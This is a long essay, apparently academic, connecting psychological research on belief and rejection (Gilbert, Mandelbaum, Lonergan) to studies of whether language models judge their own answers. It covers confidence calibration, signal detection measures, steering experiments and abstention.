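The second study tested whether an advance warning helps people reject false information. Twenty students watched smiling men and learned, before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real. Interrupting the students reduced correct answers about false smiles from 65% to 35%, with no such drop for real ones. The timing of the information made no detectable difference, which Gilbert and colleagues took to suggest that people cannot choose to start from disbelief. But only 18 students remained in the analysis, and each saw one interrupted face of each kind, so the study could easily have missed an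 effect of timing.

In a third study, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged statements about it. Speed-reading a false statement about ten seconds earlier, without having to judge it, lowered their accuracy on it from 83.1% to 75.5%. Speed-reading a true statement raised their accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%. Merely reading a statement therefore made people more likely to call it true. They may have believed it on first reading, though a feeling of familiarity could have had the same effect.

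Later experiments in *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested decisions as well as memory. Participants were given false information about a criminal defendant and asked to recommend a sentence. According to *Spinoza’s Dynamic Theory of Mind in the 21st Century* (Steinberg, 2022), the colour of the text marked which details were false, and some participants also had to monitor other information on the screen. Those participants recommended prison terms about twice as long when the false details made the crime look worse as when they made it look milder. The false details had almost no effect on people who could give the reports their full attention.

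### What happens when people already know the answer

Nobody can check from their own knowledge whether a twyrin is a doctor. The only reason to reject the sentence is the word "false" on the screen, so a student has to remember the sentence together with that word. A student who forgets the word will later get the answer wrong, even if they never believed the sentence.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, therefore repeated the experiment with real claims. In a preliminary study, they found some claims that people were sure about, such as "Soft soap is edible", and others that they were not, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur". Thirty-six students then learned whether each claim was true or false, and a tone interrupted half of the trials.

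For false claims on unfamiliar matters, interruption reduced correct answers from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert and colleagues would expect. For false claims that contradicted firm knowledge, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, which was not statistically significant. The asymmetry between true and false claims on these familiar matters was not significant either. The result for familiar claims only just missed significance, so interruption may still affect them. But it suggests that people with relevant knowledge can reject a claim quickly and without much effort.

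In two further experiments, Richter and colleagues asked people to judge the spelling of single words that formed part of true or false sentences. Although the truth of the sentences was irrelevant to the task, false sentences interfered with "yes" responses and true sentences interfered with "no" responses. People apparently checked the sentences against what they knew without being asked to. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rejecting a claim always takes deliberate effort, but it leaves open whether people very briefly accepted the false sentences before rejecting them.

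### Mandelbaum's defence

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's *Thinking is Believing* (2014) defends a stronger version of Spinoza's view, on which nobody can entertain a claim without believing it. By belief he means a state that comes in degrees and affects behaviour. On his account, merely thinking of a claim raises a person's confidence in it enough that it would normally affect what they do. Rejecting the claim afterwards takes effort, so a tired or distracted person will often fail to reject it.

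Besides the interruption studies, Mandelbaum cites an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. They rated their own ability in line with the scores even when the experimenters had told them beforehand that the scores were made up. In another study, people answered personality questions while music played. Those who had to pick out the piano notes said "yes" more often than those who did not have to listen.

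Mandelbaum accepts an odd consequence of the theory, that people must believe many contradictions, since they can reject a claim only after accepting it. He also holds that negating a thought involves rejecting it, which is hard to reconcile with Geach's example of a negation after "if". Mandelbaum could answer that he is describing how the mind processes a negation, while Geach is describing its logic. But he would still have to explain how someone can think "if the museum is not open" without forming a view about whether it is.

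In a later defence, *Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum reply to critics who attribute the results to a bias towards guessing "true". They object that these critics rely mostly on studies without the distracting task that is supposed to make rejection harder. They also cite an unpublished finding that mistaking a false sentence for a true one produces a different skin response from the opposite mistake. But they allow that people who expect deception can reject information quickly, which is a significant concession because Gilbert and colleagues had concluded that a warning did not help.

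If rejection can be fast, the theory becomes harder to test, because a defender can always suppose that people accepted a claim too briefly for any interruption to reveal it. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that people tend to treat unfamiliar claims as true when something prevents them from checking.

Even the full theory would allow for a separate act of judgment. Mandelbaum distinguishes automatic acceptance from endorsement, which is conscious and optional, and he classes endorsement as a kind of judgment. A person accepts, in his sense, everything they think of, but endorses only some of it. Lonergan's "yes" is much closer to endorsement than to acceptance.

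Spinoza's own view differs from the theory that now carries his name. Steinberg explains that Spinoza did not propose a separate mechanism for rejection. For Spinoza, ideas are affirmations, and a person stops believing one because a stronger one excludes it. The sun, for example, still looks close to someone who has learned its true distance, but that knowledge overpowers the appearance.

### Three possible structures

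These disputes leave three ways in which a system, human or artificial, might produce and check claims. They differ in what should happen when something disrupts the checking:

| Structure | If something disrupts the check | "Yes" compared with "no" | What can change separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two acts | The claim stays open, and true and false claims suffer alike | Both come from the same process and take similar effort | The verdict can change while the claim and the process that formed it stay the same |
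| One act | There is no separate check to disrupt | "No" means that the system has formed a different, stronger claim | Nothing, since whatever changes the commitment also changes how the system forms the claim |
| Acceptance by default | The system treats false claims as true, and true claims are unaffected | "Yes" takes no further work, but "no" does | Rejection can fail while acceptance continues |

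A system could also combine these structures. In Mandelbaum's account, acceptance is automatic but endorsement is a further act.

A tendency to say "yes" is poor evidence for acceptance by default. A system that grasps a claim and accepts it in two separate acts might also say "yes" when unsure, because most of the claims it has seen were true. So a language model that usually says "yes" to its own answers could be accepting them by default or judging them separately. A better test would disrupt the checking and see whether accuracy falls only on false claims. The system would also need a way to answer "I don't know", since otherwise a claim it has left open could look like one it has accepted.

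A change of mind is also compatible with a single act. When the model in the Australian example says "No" to "Sydney", it may have formed a new claim in which "Canberra" outweighs "Sydney". Newman's cases suggest testing whether a verdict can change while the signal behind the answer stays the same. That test would therefore also have to hold the strength of the alternatives constant.

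## What would show that a model judges separately from answering

People who press the wrong key in a fast laboratory task often know it at once, without being told, and a theory of confidence has to explain how. Fleming and Daw (2017) give a mathematical account in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. They mainly ask whether the signal that selects a response is also the only signal available for evaluating it. The same question applies to a language model that answers "Sydney" and then outputs "No".

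### One signal or two

Fleming and Daw consider a person who has to say whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The person has only noisy evidence, represented by a number that tends to be positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion, and answers "right" if the number is above zero. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct:

confidence = P(answer is correct | evidence available for the rating, answer given)

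On a first-order account, the rating is based on the same number that selected the answer, whereas on a second-order account it is based on a different number that is correlated with the first but has its own noise. Fleming and Daw compare the second-order case to rating someone else's decision. The rater has separate evidence about the stimulus, knows the other person's answer, and has some idea of how reliable that person is.

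In the Australian example, suppose that Sydney and Canberra are the only options, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. On a first-order account, the model's confidence in "Sydney" is 0.55. Its confidence in the answer it gives can never be below 0.5, because it would have answered "Canberra" if Canberra had been more probable. It therefore answers "Yes" when asked whether "Sydney" is correct.

Now suppose that a partly separate process compares the finished answer with what the model has learned about Australia, and this evidence favours Canberra by 12 to 1. The answer "Sydney" is also evidence, and if the model gets 80% of such questions right, it counts 4 to 1 in Sydney's favour. If the two pieces of evidence have independent errors, the combined odds are 12 to 4 for Canberra, so confidence in "Sydney" is 0.25 and the verdict is "No". If the separate evidence favoured Canberra by only 2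 to 1, confidence in "Sydney" would be 0.67 and the model would miss the error.

Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case, in which new evidence arrives after the decision and adds to the original evidence. If the new evidence favors Canberra 12 to 1, combining it with the original probabilities of 0.55 for Sydney and 0.45 for Canberra lowers confidence in "Sydney" to 0.09. This case may be the closest match to a language model, since later positions in the text can access the activations behind "Sydney" as well as anything the model computes afterwards. Here, detecting an error requires extra evidence but not necessarily a separate evaluator, because the process that chose the answer may have kept running.

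The extra evidence a model uses to judge an answer has to be at least partly independent of the evidence it used to produce that answer. If the two signals were perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second would only repeat the first, and the model could not detect any of its errors. Similarly, a proofreader who shares all of an author's misconceptions will miss the mistakes that come from them.

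As a stimulus gets clearer, people often become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. This pattern is poor evidence for a second signal, even though it looks like error detection, because Fleming and Daw show that a first-order system produces it too. When the stimulus is clear, a wrong answer usually comes from evidence that only just crossed zero, so confidence is low even without a second signal.

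Better evidence comes from an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Their confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong decisions better when given after the decision than before it. Fleming and Daw had predicted this, because on a second-order account the rater learns something from the decision itself. But people who rated afterwards may also have had more time to think, which could produce the same improvement.

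### Whether a single signal can reveal an error

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply the two accounts to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They argue that a first-order system cannot identify its own answer as a mistake, because under greedy choice that answer is by definition the one with the highest probability.

This is correct with two options. With more, it depends on what counts as detecting an error. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.35 to Sydney, 0.30 to Canberra, 0.20 to Melbourne and 0.15 to Perth, and answers "Sydney". These probabilities imply a 65% chance that the answer is wrong, so a first-order system could label the answer "probably wrong" without any further signal. It could not name a better answer, because every alternative is less likely. Fleming and Daw count an error as detected only if some alternative seems more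 likely than the chosen answer, so by their standard the claim holds here too.

Whether a model's rejection of its own answer shows separate judgment also depends on how the software picks tokens. Under sampling, a model that gives "Sydney" the original probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.40 will sometimes answer "Canberra", and a first-order system could then reject that answer in favour of "Sydney". Kumaran and colleagues used greedy choice, which always takes the most probable next token. This rules out the problem for one-token answers but not always for longer ones, and the answers in their study were typically one to three tokens long.

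A model's verdict on its answer can also differ from the answer's probability and still come from the same set of probabilities. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, asked people which of three groups a dot belonged to and how confident they were, on a four-point scale. The difference in probability between the two most probable groups explained the ratings better than the probability of the chosen group did. So if a model gives "Sydney" 0.45, it might be much less confident when Canberra has 0.40 than when eleven other cities have 0.05 each. A researcher who compared the model's confidence only with the 0.45 could mistake this variation for evidence of a second signal.

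### Sensitivity and bias

A model that often says "No" will reject many of its errors by chance, and one that nearly always says "Yes" may miss errors it could have detected. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′) from the tendency to say "Yes" (bias, c). Both measures use the share of right answers that the model accepts, H, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts, F:

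d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.05. A d′ of zero means the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means it is biased towards answering "Yes".

| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
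| Balanced (invented) | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Lenient (invented) | 98% | 50% | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Indiscriminate (invented) | 90% | 90% | 0.00 | −1.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions | 98% | 68% | 1.67 | −1.34 |

For the lenient validator, z(H) is 2.05 and z(F) is 0, which gives a d′ of 2.05 and a c of about −1.03. It accepts three times as many wrong answers as the balanced validator, yet it separates right from wrong slightly better. The last row comes from Kumaran and colleagues. Recalculating from the rounded percentages gives slightly lower figures. Gemma accepts about two thirds of its errors, largely because it has a strong bias towards "Yes", but its verdicts still carry a good deal of information.

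The percentage of correct verdicts would hide this. If 80% of a model's answers are right, a validator that accepts everything is correct 80% of the time. But d′ assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, and if that assumption is wrong, a change in bias can look like a change in sensitivity.

### Six tests

A separate judgment should be able to reject the answer the model has just given. To test this, researchers can have a model answer with greedy decoding, ask it whether the answer is right, and compare how often it rejects right and wrong answers. The model fails if it accepts every answer or rejects right and wrong answers equally often (d′ = 0). Since a single signal can be enough to produce the verdict "probably wrong", stronger evidence would be a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital, then rejects "Sydney" and accepts "Canberra".

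The verdict should also carry information that the answer's probability lacks. Imagine 200 answers, each with a probability of 0.55, of which 110 are right. A verdict based on that probability alone cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If the model accepts 90 of the 110 right answers and only 40 of the 90 wrong ones, it must be using something else. With real data, researchers can predict which answers are right from their probabilities, then add the verdicts and see whether the predictions improve. If they don't, the model fails this test. Given Li and Ma's result, the comparison should also include the probabilities of the alternative answers.

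This test has to predict whether the answers are right. Finding something besides probability that predicts the verdicts isn't enough, because the model could just tend to say "Yes" on familiar topics. For people, Fleming and Daw use meta-d′, which is the d′ a person would need in the original task to account for how well their confidence separates right from wrong decisions. If meta-d′ is higher than the person's actual d′, their confidence probably draws on evidence that did not go into the decision.

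Lonergan held that a judgment rests on grasping that a claim's conditions hold, so if a condition stops holding, the verdict on the same answer should change. Suppose a text says that a museum opens every Monday except on public holidays and that next Monday is an ordinary working day, and the candidate answer is "The museum will be open next Monday." If researchers change the working day to a public holiday, the verdict should go from "Yes" to "No", but if they change only the museum's name, it should stay the same. A model fails if the holiday doesn't affect its verdict or if the name affects it just as much. Passing is weaker evidence of a separate act, because the holiday also makes the model less likely to give that answer. Researchers would need cases in which the verdict changes with the condition but the answer's probability does not.

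A person can decline to judge, so a model should be able to withhold its verdict when it lacks sufficient grounds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for answers that also works for verdicts. The instructions state that a correct response earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

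p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so a model should respond if it is 80% sure (an expected 0.2 points) and abstain if it is 70% sure (−0.2). A model fails if it never withholds a verdict, withholds good verdicts as readily as bad ones, or ignores the stated penalty.

Failing this test could reflect training rather than a lack of ability. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores have a reason to produce models that guess. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of 2025 with stated thresholds. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but when the penalty for an error was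 3 or 9 points, they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

The model should also revise an answer, look it up or decline to use it more often after rejecting it than after accepting it. A model that goes on to repeat answers it has rejected fails this test. But the word "No" can prompt a revision by itself, because in ordinary writing a correction often follows it. In the set-up of Kumaran and colleagues, for example, the request for a second answer repeats the model's verdict. To check for this effect, researchers could insert "No" where the model would have said "Yes". If the model then revises as often and as well as it does after its own "No", the word is driving the revision and the evaluation may have no effect.

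Finally, the model should also be able to judge answers in subjects where developers didn't train it to do so. A model trained to check arithmetic may have learned only what wrong sums look like, and its verdicts on history could then be worthless. We should expect some decline, since people also judge poorly in fields they don't know. The clearest failure would be a model that keeps giving firm verdicts in a new field even though its d′ there is zero.

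A system whose only signal is its answer probabilities could pass several of these tests. It could withhold a verdict when its highest probability is low, look up the answer in those cases, and do both on any subject. But it could not reject a greedily chosen one-token answer in favour of a better one, or add information that its probabilities lack. Those two results would be the best evidence of a separate process. The other tests help establish whether that process counts as judgment, because a second signal could be independent of the first and still be only another guess at the answer.

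### The objection that every verdict needs another

Some would reject all such tests because a verdict is only another generated token. If "Sydney" does not count as a judgment until the model has assessed it, "No" shouldn't either. A user could ask whether "No" was correct, but the reply would need assessment too. The model therefore never judges unless some token counts as a judgment without further assessment, and if one can, it is unclear why "Sydney" could not.

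The objection does show that repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" won't turn an answer into a judgment. Another check is useful only if it adds new evidence. In the worked example, a third check based on the same evidence would give "Sydney" 0.25 again.

However, the objection holds only if an output needs a further verdict to become a judgment. By that standard people could never judge either, since each "yes" would need another "yes" to make it a judgment. Lonergan avoids this regress because, in his account, a "yes" rests on grasping that the evidence is sufficient, and that grasp is not itself a judgment.

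The counterpart in a model would be an internal evaluation that the verdict expresses. It would consist of activations, not tokens, and could exist before anyone asked for a verdict. In their study of verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues copied the activation just after an answer from one run into another. The stated confidence moved towards that of the first run, even though the question and answer had not changed. An internal evaluation and the process that selects the answer are both computation, but they may still depend on different information. The objection that an evaluation is just computation does not settle whether they do, or whether any such evaluation amounts to grasping sufficient grounds.

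### The objection that every generator contains a classifier

Another objection is that models can tell right answers from wrong ones without a separate act of judgment. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid text "implicitly requires answering" whether each possible response is valid. They support this with a proof that links a model's errors to its performance on a yes-or-no task they call "Is-It-Valid".

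The proof divides all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. The training text contains only valid ones. Half the items in the yes-or-no task come from the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier is just the model's own probabilities with a cut-off. It accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any such model,

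err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_IIV is the share of items the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the cut-off and those texts' share of the training text. When there are many questions, |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any one question, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question.

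The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make:

1. It may accept an error. The model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the task. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_IIV.
2. It may reject valid texts. If these make up a share s of the training text, they make up s/2 of the task. A model with δ = 0 also gives a total probability of s to texts below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.

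Suppose a model has to give the birthdays of 100 people. It knows 80 of them, and for the other 20 it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", although the training text always gives the date. The cut-off is 1/364. The classifier makes no mistakes about the 80 known birthdays. For the other 20, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so it rejects them all, including the right one. Right dates make up half the task, so err_IIV is 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.10. Both the model and the training text give 0.80 to answers above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then

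2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.1945,

and the model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 0.1995.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in base models, because training should already have scaled the probabilities above the cut-off up or down if doing so would improve the model's predictions. Later training can disrupt this calibration, so the result is less informative about chat models.

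The proof shows that anyone with access to a generator's probabilities can turn them into a classifier by applying a cut-off, without adding any new process. A model's ability to sort valid from invalid text is therefore not enough to show that it judges separately from answering. But the proof does not show that the model itself ever applies the cut-off, or that a verdict it gives when asked comes from this classifier. The yes-or-no task is also easier in one respect than checking one's own answers, because its errors are random, whereas the errors in a model's own answers tend to be the ones to which it assigns the highest probability.

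A classifier that accepts an answer when the model's probability for it is above a cut-off can only follow the order of those probabilities. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.40. Any cut-off low enough to accept "Canberra" also accepts "Sydney". If the model answers "Sydney" under greedy decoding, then rejects it and accepts "Canberra", this classifier cannot explain the change.

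## Confidence: what it tracks and whether the model acts on it

A student sees from her old geography tests that she gets about 90% of questions on capitals right and 60% of questions on rivers. On the next test she writes "90%" beside every capital and "60%" beside every river. Her confidence will be well calibrated, and it will discriminate a little between right and wrong answers, since she gets rivers wrong more often. But she hasn't assessed any particular answer, and she would write "90%" whether she gave Australia's capital as Canberra or Sydney.

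Calibrated confidence is not by itself a judgment. It might reflect the evidence for an answer, how strongly the model leans towards that answer, or a record of past results. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where they would lead to different confidence levels. They can also check whether the model acts on its confidence, such as by declining to answer when that confidence is low.

### Asking after the answer and asking before it

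Early work at Anthropic measured confidence at two different moments. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had a model rate its own answers by the probability it gave to "True". They called this score P(True), and Phalod used the same kind of score. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and no chat training. Its answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

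Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The examples seem to have taught the model what numbers to give more than they helped it assess individual answers.

P(True) also improved when the model was given five of its sampled answers before assessing one of them. In one prompt about the third president of the United States, the list contained Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, and the model then had to assess whether Monroe was correct. Such a list may help by presenting alternatives, but it also shows how strongly the model's answers concentrate on one option (its output consistency), so some of the improvement could come from little more than counting the answers.

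The second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability the model gives, before answering, that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output of the model to predict, from the question alone, what share would be right. In Lonergan's terms, P(IK) is about the model, unlike P(True), which is about the presidents.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. It transferred unevenly to other tasks, with 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing short programs and 0.61 on completing passages from stories, and its calibration on new tasks was often poor. Relevant information in the prompt raised P(IK). When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Correct hints for mathematical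 problems also raised P(IK). Incorrect hints raised it less, and hints meant for other problems lowered it.

P(IK) might still measure only how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A could answer and 41% on questions that only B could answer. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. General difficulty cannot explain why each model's average was higher on the questions only it could answer, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model. But differences of five to seven percentage points are small, and P(IK) may mostly measure difficulty.

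### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what models learn from this kind of training. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning. For each question they calculated accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and output consistency:

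output consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is largest when they are all equal. An invented question about Australia's capital shows how far accuracy and output consistency can diverge:

| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
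| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A model that nearly always answers "Sydney" is exactly as consistent as one that nearly always answers "Canberra".

Before training, the researchers asked each model for its percentage chance of answering a question correctly. These estimates barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). The researchers then added small trainable components and a probe to each model and trained them to predict its accuracy. On topics left out of the training data, the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the increase may come from the change of method, because the first figure uses the models' written estimates and the second uses the probe's readings.

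Averaging also obscures a pattern across individual questions. When Yax and colleagues plotted Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence against its accuracy on medical questions, they got a U shape. Confidence was high where the model was nearly always right, low where its accuracy was middling, and high again on many questions where accuracy was close to zero, because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The table shows why this happens if confidence follows output consistency, which is high at both extremes of accuracy and low between them. When the researchers plotted confidence against output consistency instead, the points fell almost on a straight line (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy).

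On arithmetic, the result reversed. The same model's trained confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected this was because the arithmetic test resembled the training data. For example, the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication, and the test used easy multiplication. The medical test, by contrast, covered whole subjects, such as ophthalmology, that were missing from the training data.

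Further tests supported this explanation. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed output consistency on science or medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched output consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). On science and medicine, the models first learned to follow output consistency. With more training, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but did not improve similarly on the test topics.

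A probe on the final layer might detect output consistency only because the model computes its answer probabilities there. The researchers therefore repeated the study with the probe halfway through each model. Confidence still followed output consistency on science and medicine, but on arithmetic accuracy's advantage over consistency nearly disappeared. The models evidently carry information about their own consistency well before the final layer.

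### Why confident errors are the decisive case

Many errors don't help decide between a first-order and a second-order account of confidence. If a model asked for Australia's capital divides its probability between Sydney and Canberra and answers "Sydney", both accounts allow it to report low confidence. But if it gives Sydney 0.97, a first-order system, which reads its confidence from those probabilities, must report high confidence. A model could report low confidence in that answer only by using further evidence. In the study by Yax and colleagues, confidence on unfamiliar topics stayed high for many errors of this kind, as a first-order account predicts.

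On arithmetic, the trained confidence did fall for sums that the model reliably got wrong. Yax and colleagues compare this to the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model work and learned where it fails, which is the kind of knowledge the student has from her old tests. Another possible explanation is that training taught the network to do the sums better than the original model could. Either way, the predictor is no longer quite the same system whose answers it predicts, because the added components left the network unable to answer questions.

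The models also gave their confidence before answering. They could see the options and may have begun to favour one, but they had not yet given an answer to judge. The study therefore tests whether a model can tell in advance if it knows the answer, not whether it can check an answer it has given. A model might fail at the first and succeed at the second, as people do when they notice a mistake only after making it.

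Yax and colleagues suggest a more general reason for the result. A model has direct access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They conclude that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from the inside. This conclusion is premature, because beliefs can conflict with one another. A person who is sure that Sydney is Australia's capital may also remember that the country's parliament meets in Canberra, and could discover the mistake by comparing the two beliefs. Experiments on answers a model has already given could test whether it ever makes that connection.

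Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence about what they saw followed their self-consistency (how likely they were to give the same answer again) more closely than their accuracy. If human confidence often works this way, a model's dependence on consistency doesn't distinguish it from people, and confidence may be a poor place to look for judgment in either.

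### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

If a model's confidence reflects its evidence, it should change when the evidence does. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested this with descriptions of 45 invented patients. Each description contained signs of Alzheimer-type decline (such as poor delayed recall), signs of cognitive problems caused by depression (such as low mood and poor sleep), or a mixture of the two. A small model, gpt-4.1-nano, had to choose between the two diagnoses and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It did this for each patient under three versions of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials.

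Some descriptions were clear, some included signs that pointed to the other diagnosis, and some left out useful information, such as a relative's account or cognitive test results. After adjusting for how strongly the signs favoured one diagnosis, Nazzal found that missing information lowered confidence by about 4.8 points. Conflicting information had no detectable effect (0.1 points, p = 0.94).

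In Lonergan's account, missing test results mean that a condition for the diagnosis may not be fulfilled, while conflicting signs raise a further pertinent question, such as whether depression could explain the memory loss. The model's confidence seems to have responded to missing results but not to conflicting signs. The model did worst on patients with moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline and some signs of depression. It diagnosed only 44% of these cases correctly, with an average confidence of 73%.

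But before the adjustment, confidence did fall when signs conflicted. The averages that Nazzal reports for each type of case work out at a confidence of 81% for clear descriptions, 77% for conflicting ones and 71% for incomplete ones. The adjustment probably removed the difference between clear and conflicting cases because a conflicting sign also makes the overall balance of evidence more even. The model may therefore have responded to that balance, with no additional effect from the conflict itself. This may be reasonable, since someone who weighs six signs against four might be as confident as someone who has two signs and nothing against them.

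The sample is also very small. The 44% comes from nine trials using only three patients, and the model made seven errors in the whole study. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.88), and it was about five points higher on right answers even after adjustment for the strength of the evidence. But Nazzal estimated a meta-d′ of 1.07 against a d′ of 3.46, so the confidence ratings captured less than a third of the sensitivity the model showed in its diagnoses, whereas a second source of evidence could have raised meta-d′ above d′. Seven errors are too few for a reliable estimate, however.

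### Whether confidence controls abstention

A person who judges that an answer lacks sufficient grounds should be less willing to give it. Kumaran and colleagues studied whether models use confidence in this way. The experiment in which they steered Gemma's confidence was one of the study's four phases. The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with further tests on Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

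In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and had no way to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to improve its calibration. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They took both measurements before mentioning abstaining to the model.

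The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Token probability from the first phase predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant material on Wikipedia. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its earlier confidence was 77%. The prompt encouraged caution with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

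In the third phase, the steering experiment on Gemma, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, across the middle layers where steering worked best. Its usual rate was about 28%. In a statistical analysis, a shift in the model's confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how it turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

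Steering had a large effect on behaviour, but whether the researchers were steering confidence is less clear. They chose the high-confidence and low-confidence examples by subtracting the probability of abstaining (option 5) from the probability of the best answer, so the resulting direction may contain a simple preference for or against option 5. The statistical analysis has a similar weakness, because it measured the shift in confidence partly by how much probability moved from option 5 to the other options, which is nearly the same as measuring how much less often the model abstained.

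In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its original token probability and the threshold affected abstention about equally. But it didn't follow the instruction accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma's behavior hardly changed until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

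These results support the claim that models can use information about their uncertainty when they decide whether to answer, though a first-order system could do the same. More interestingly, verbal confidence also helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for token probability, in all four models and in both the second and fourth phases. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.3 to 0.4). Kumaran and colleagues regard this as consistent with a second signal that evaluates the answer.

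To be evidence of judgment, a second signal should add information about whether the answer is right. Here verbal confidence improved the prediction of abstention, but it predicted correctness less well than the other confidence measure. The researchers also looked in Gemma's activations just before the answer for information about correctness that neither confidence measure contained. That information did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). So Gemma seems to have abstained based on how confident it was, with no further information about whether it was right.

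The study covers only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning steps. The researchers also tested Llama 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, which left too little variation to analyse. That low rate is still relevant to whether models in general act on their confidence.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

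*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a later paper by the study's lead researcher, compares how well a model's reported confidence predicts abstention with how well it predicts correctness. Models answered questions and reported their confidence. In a later prompt, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

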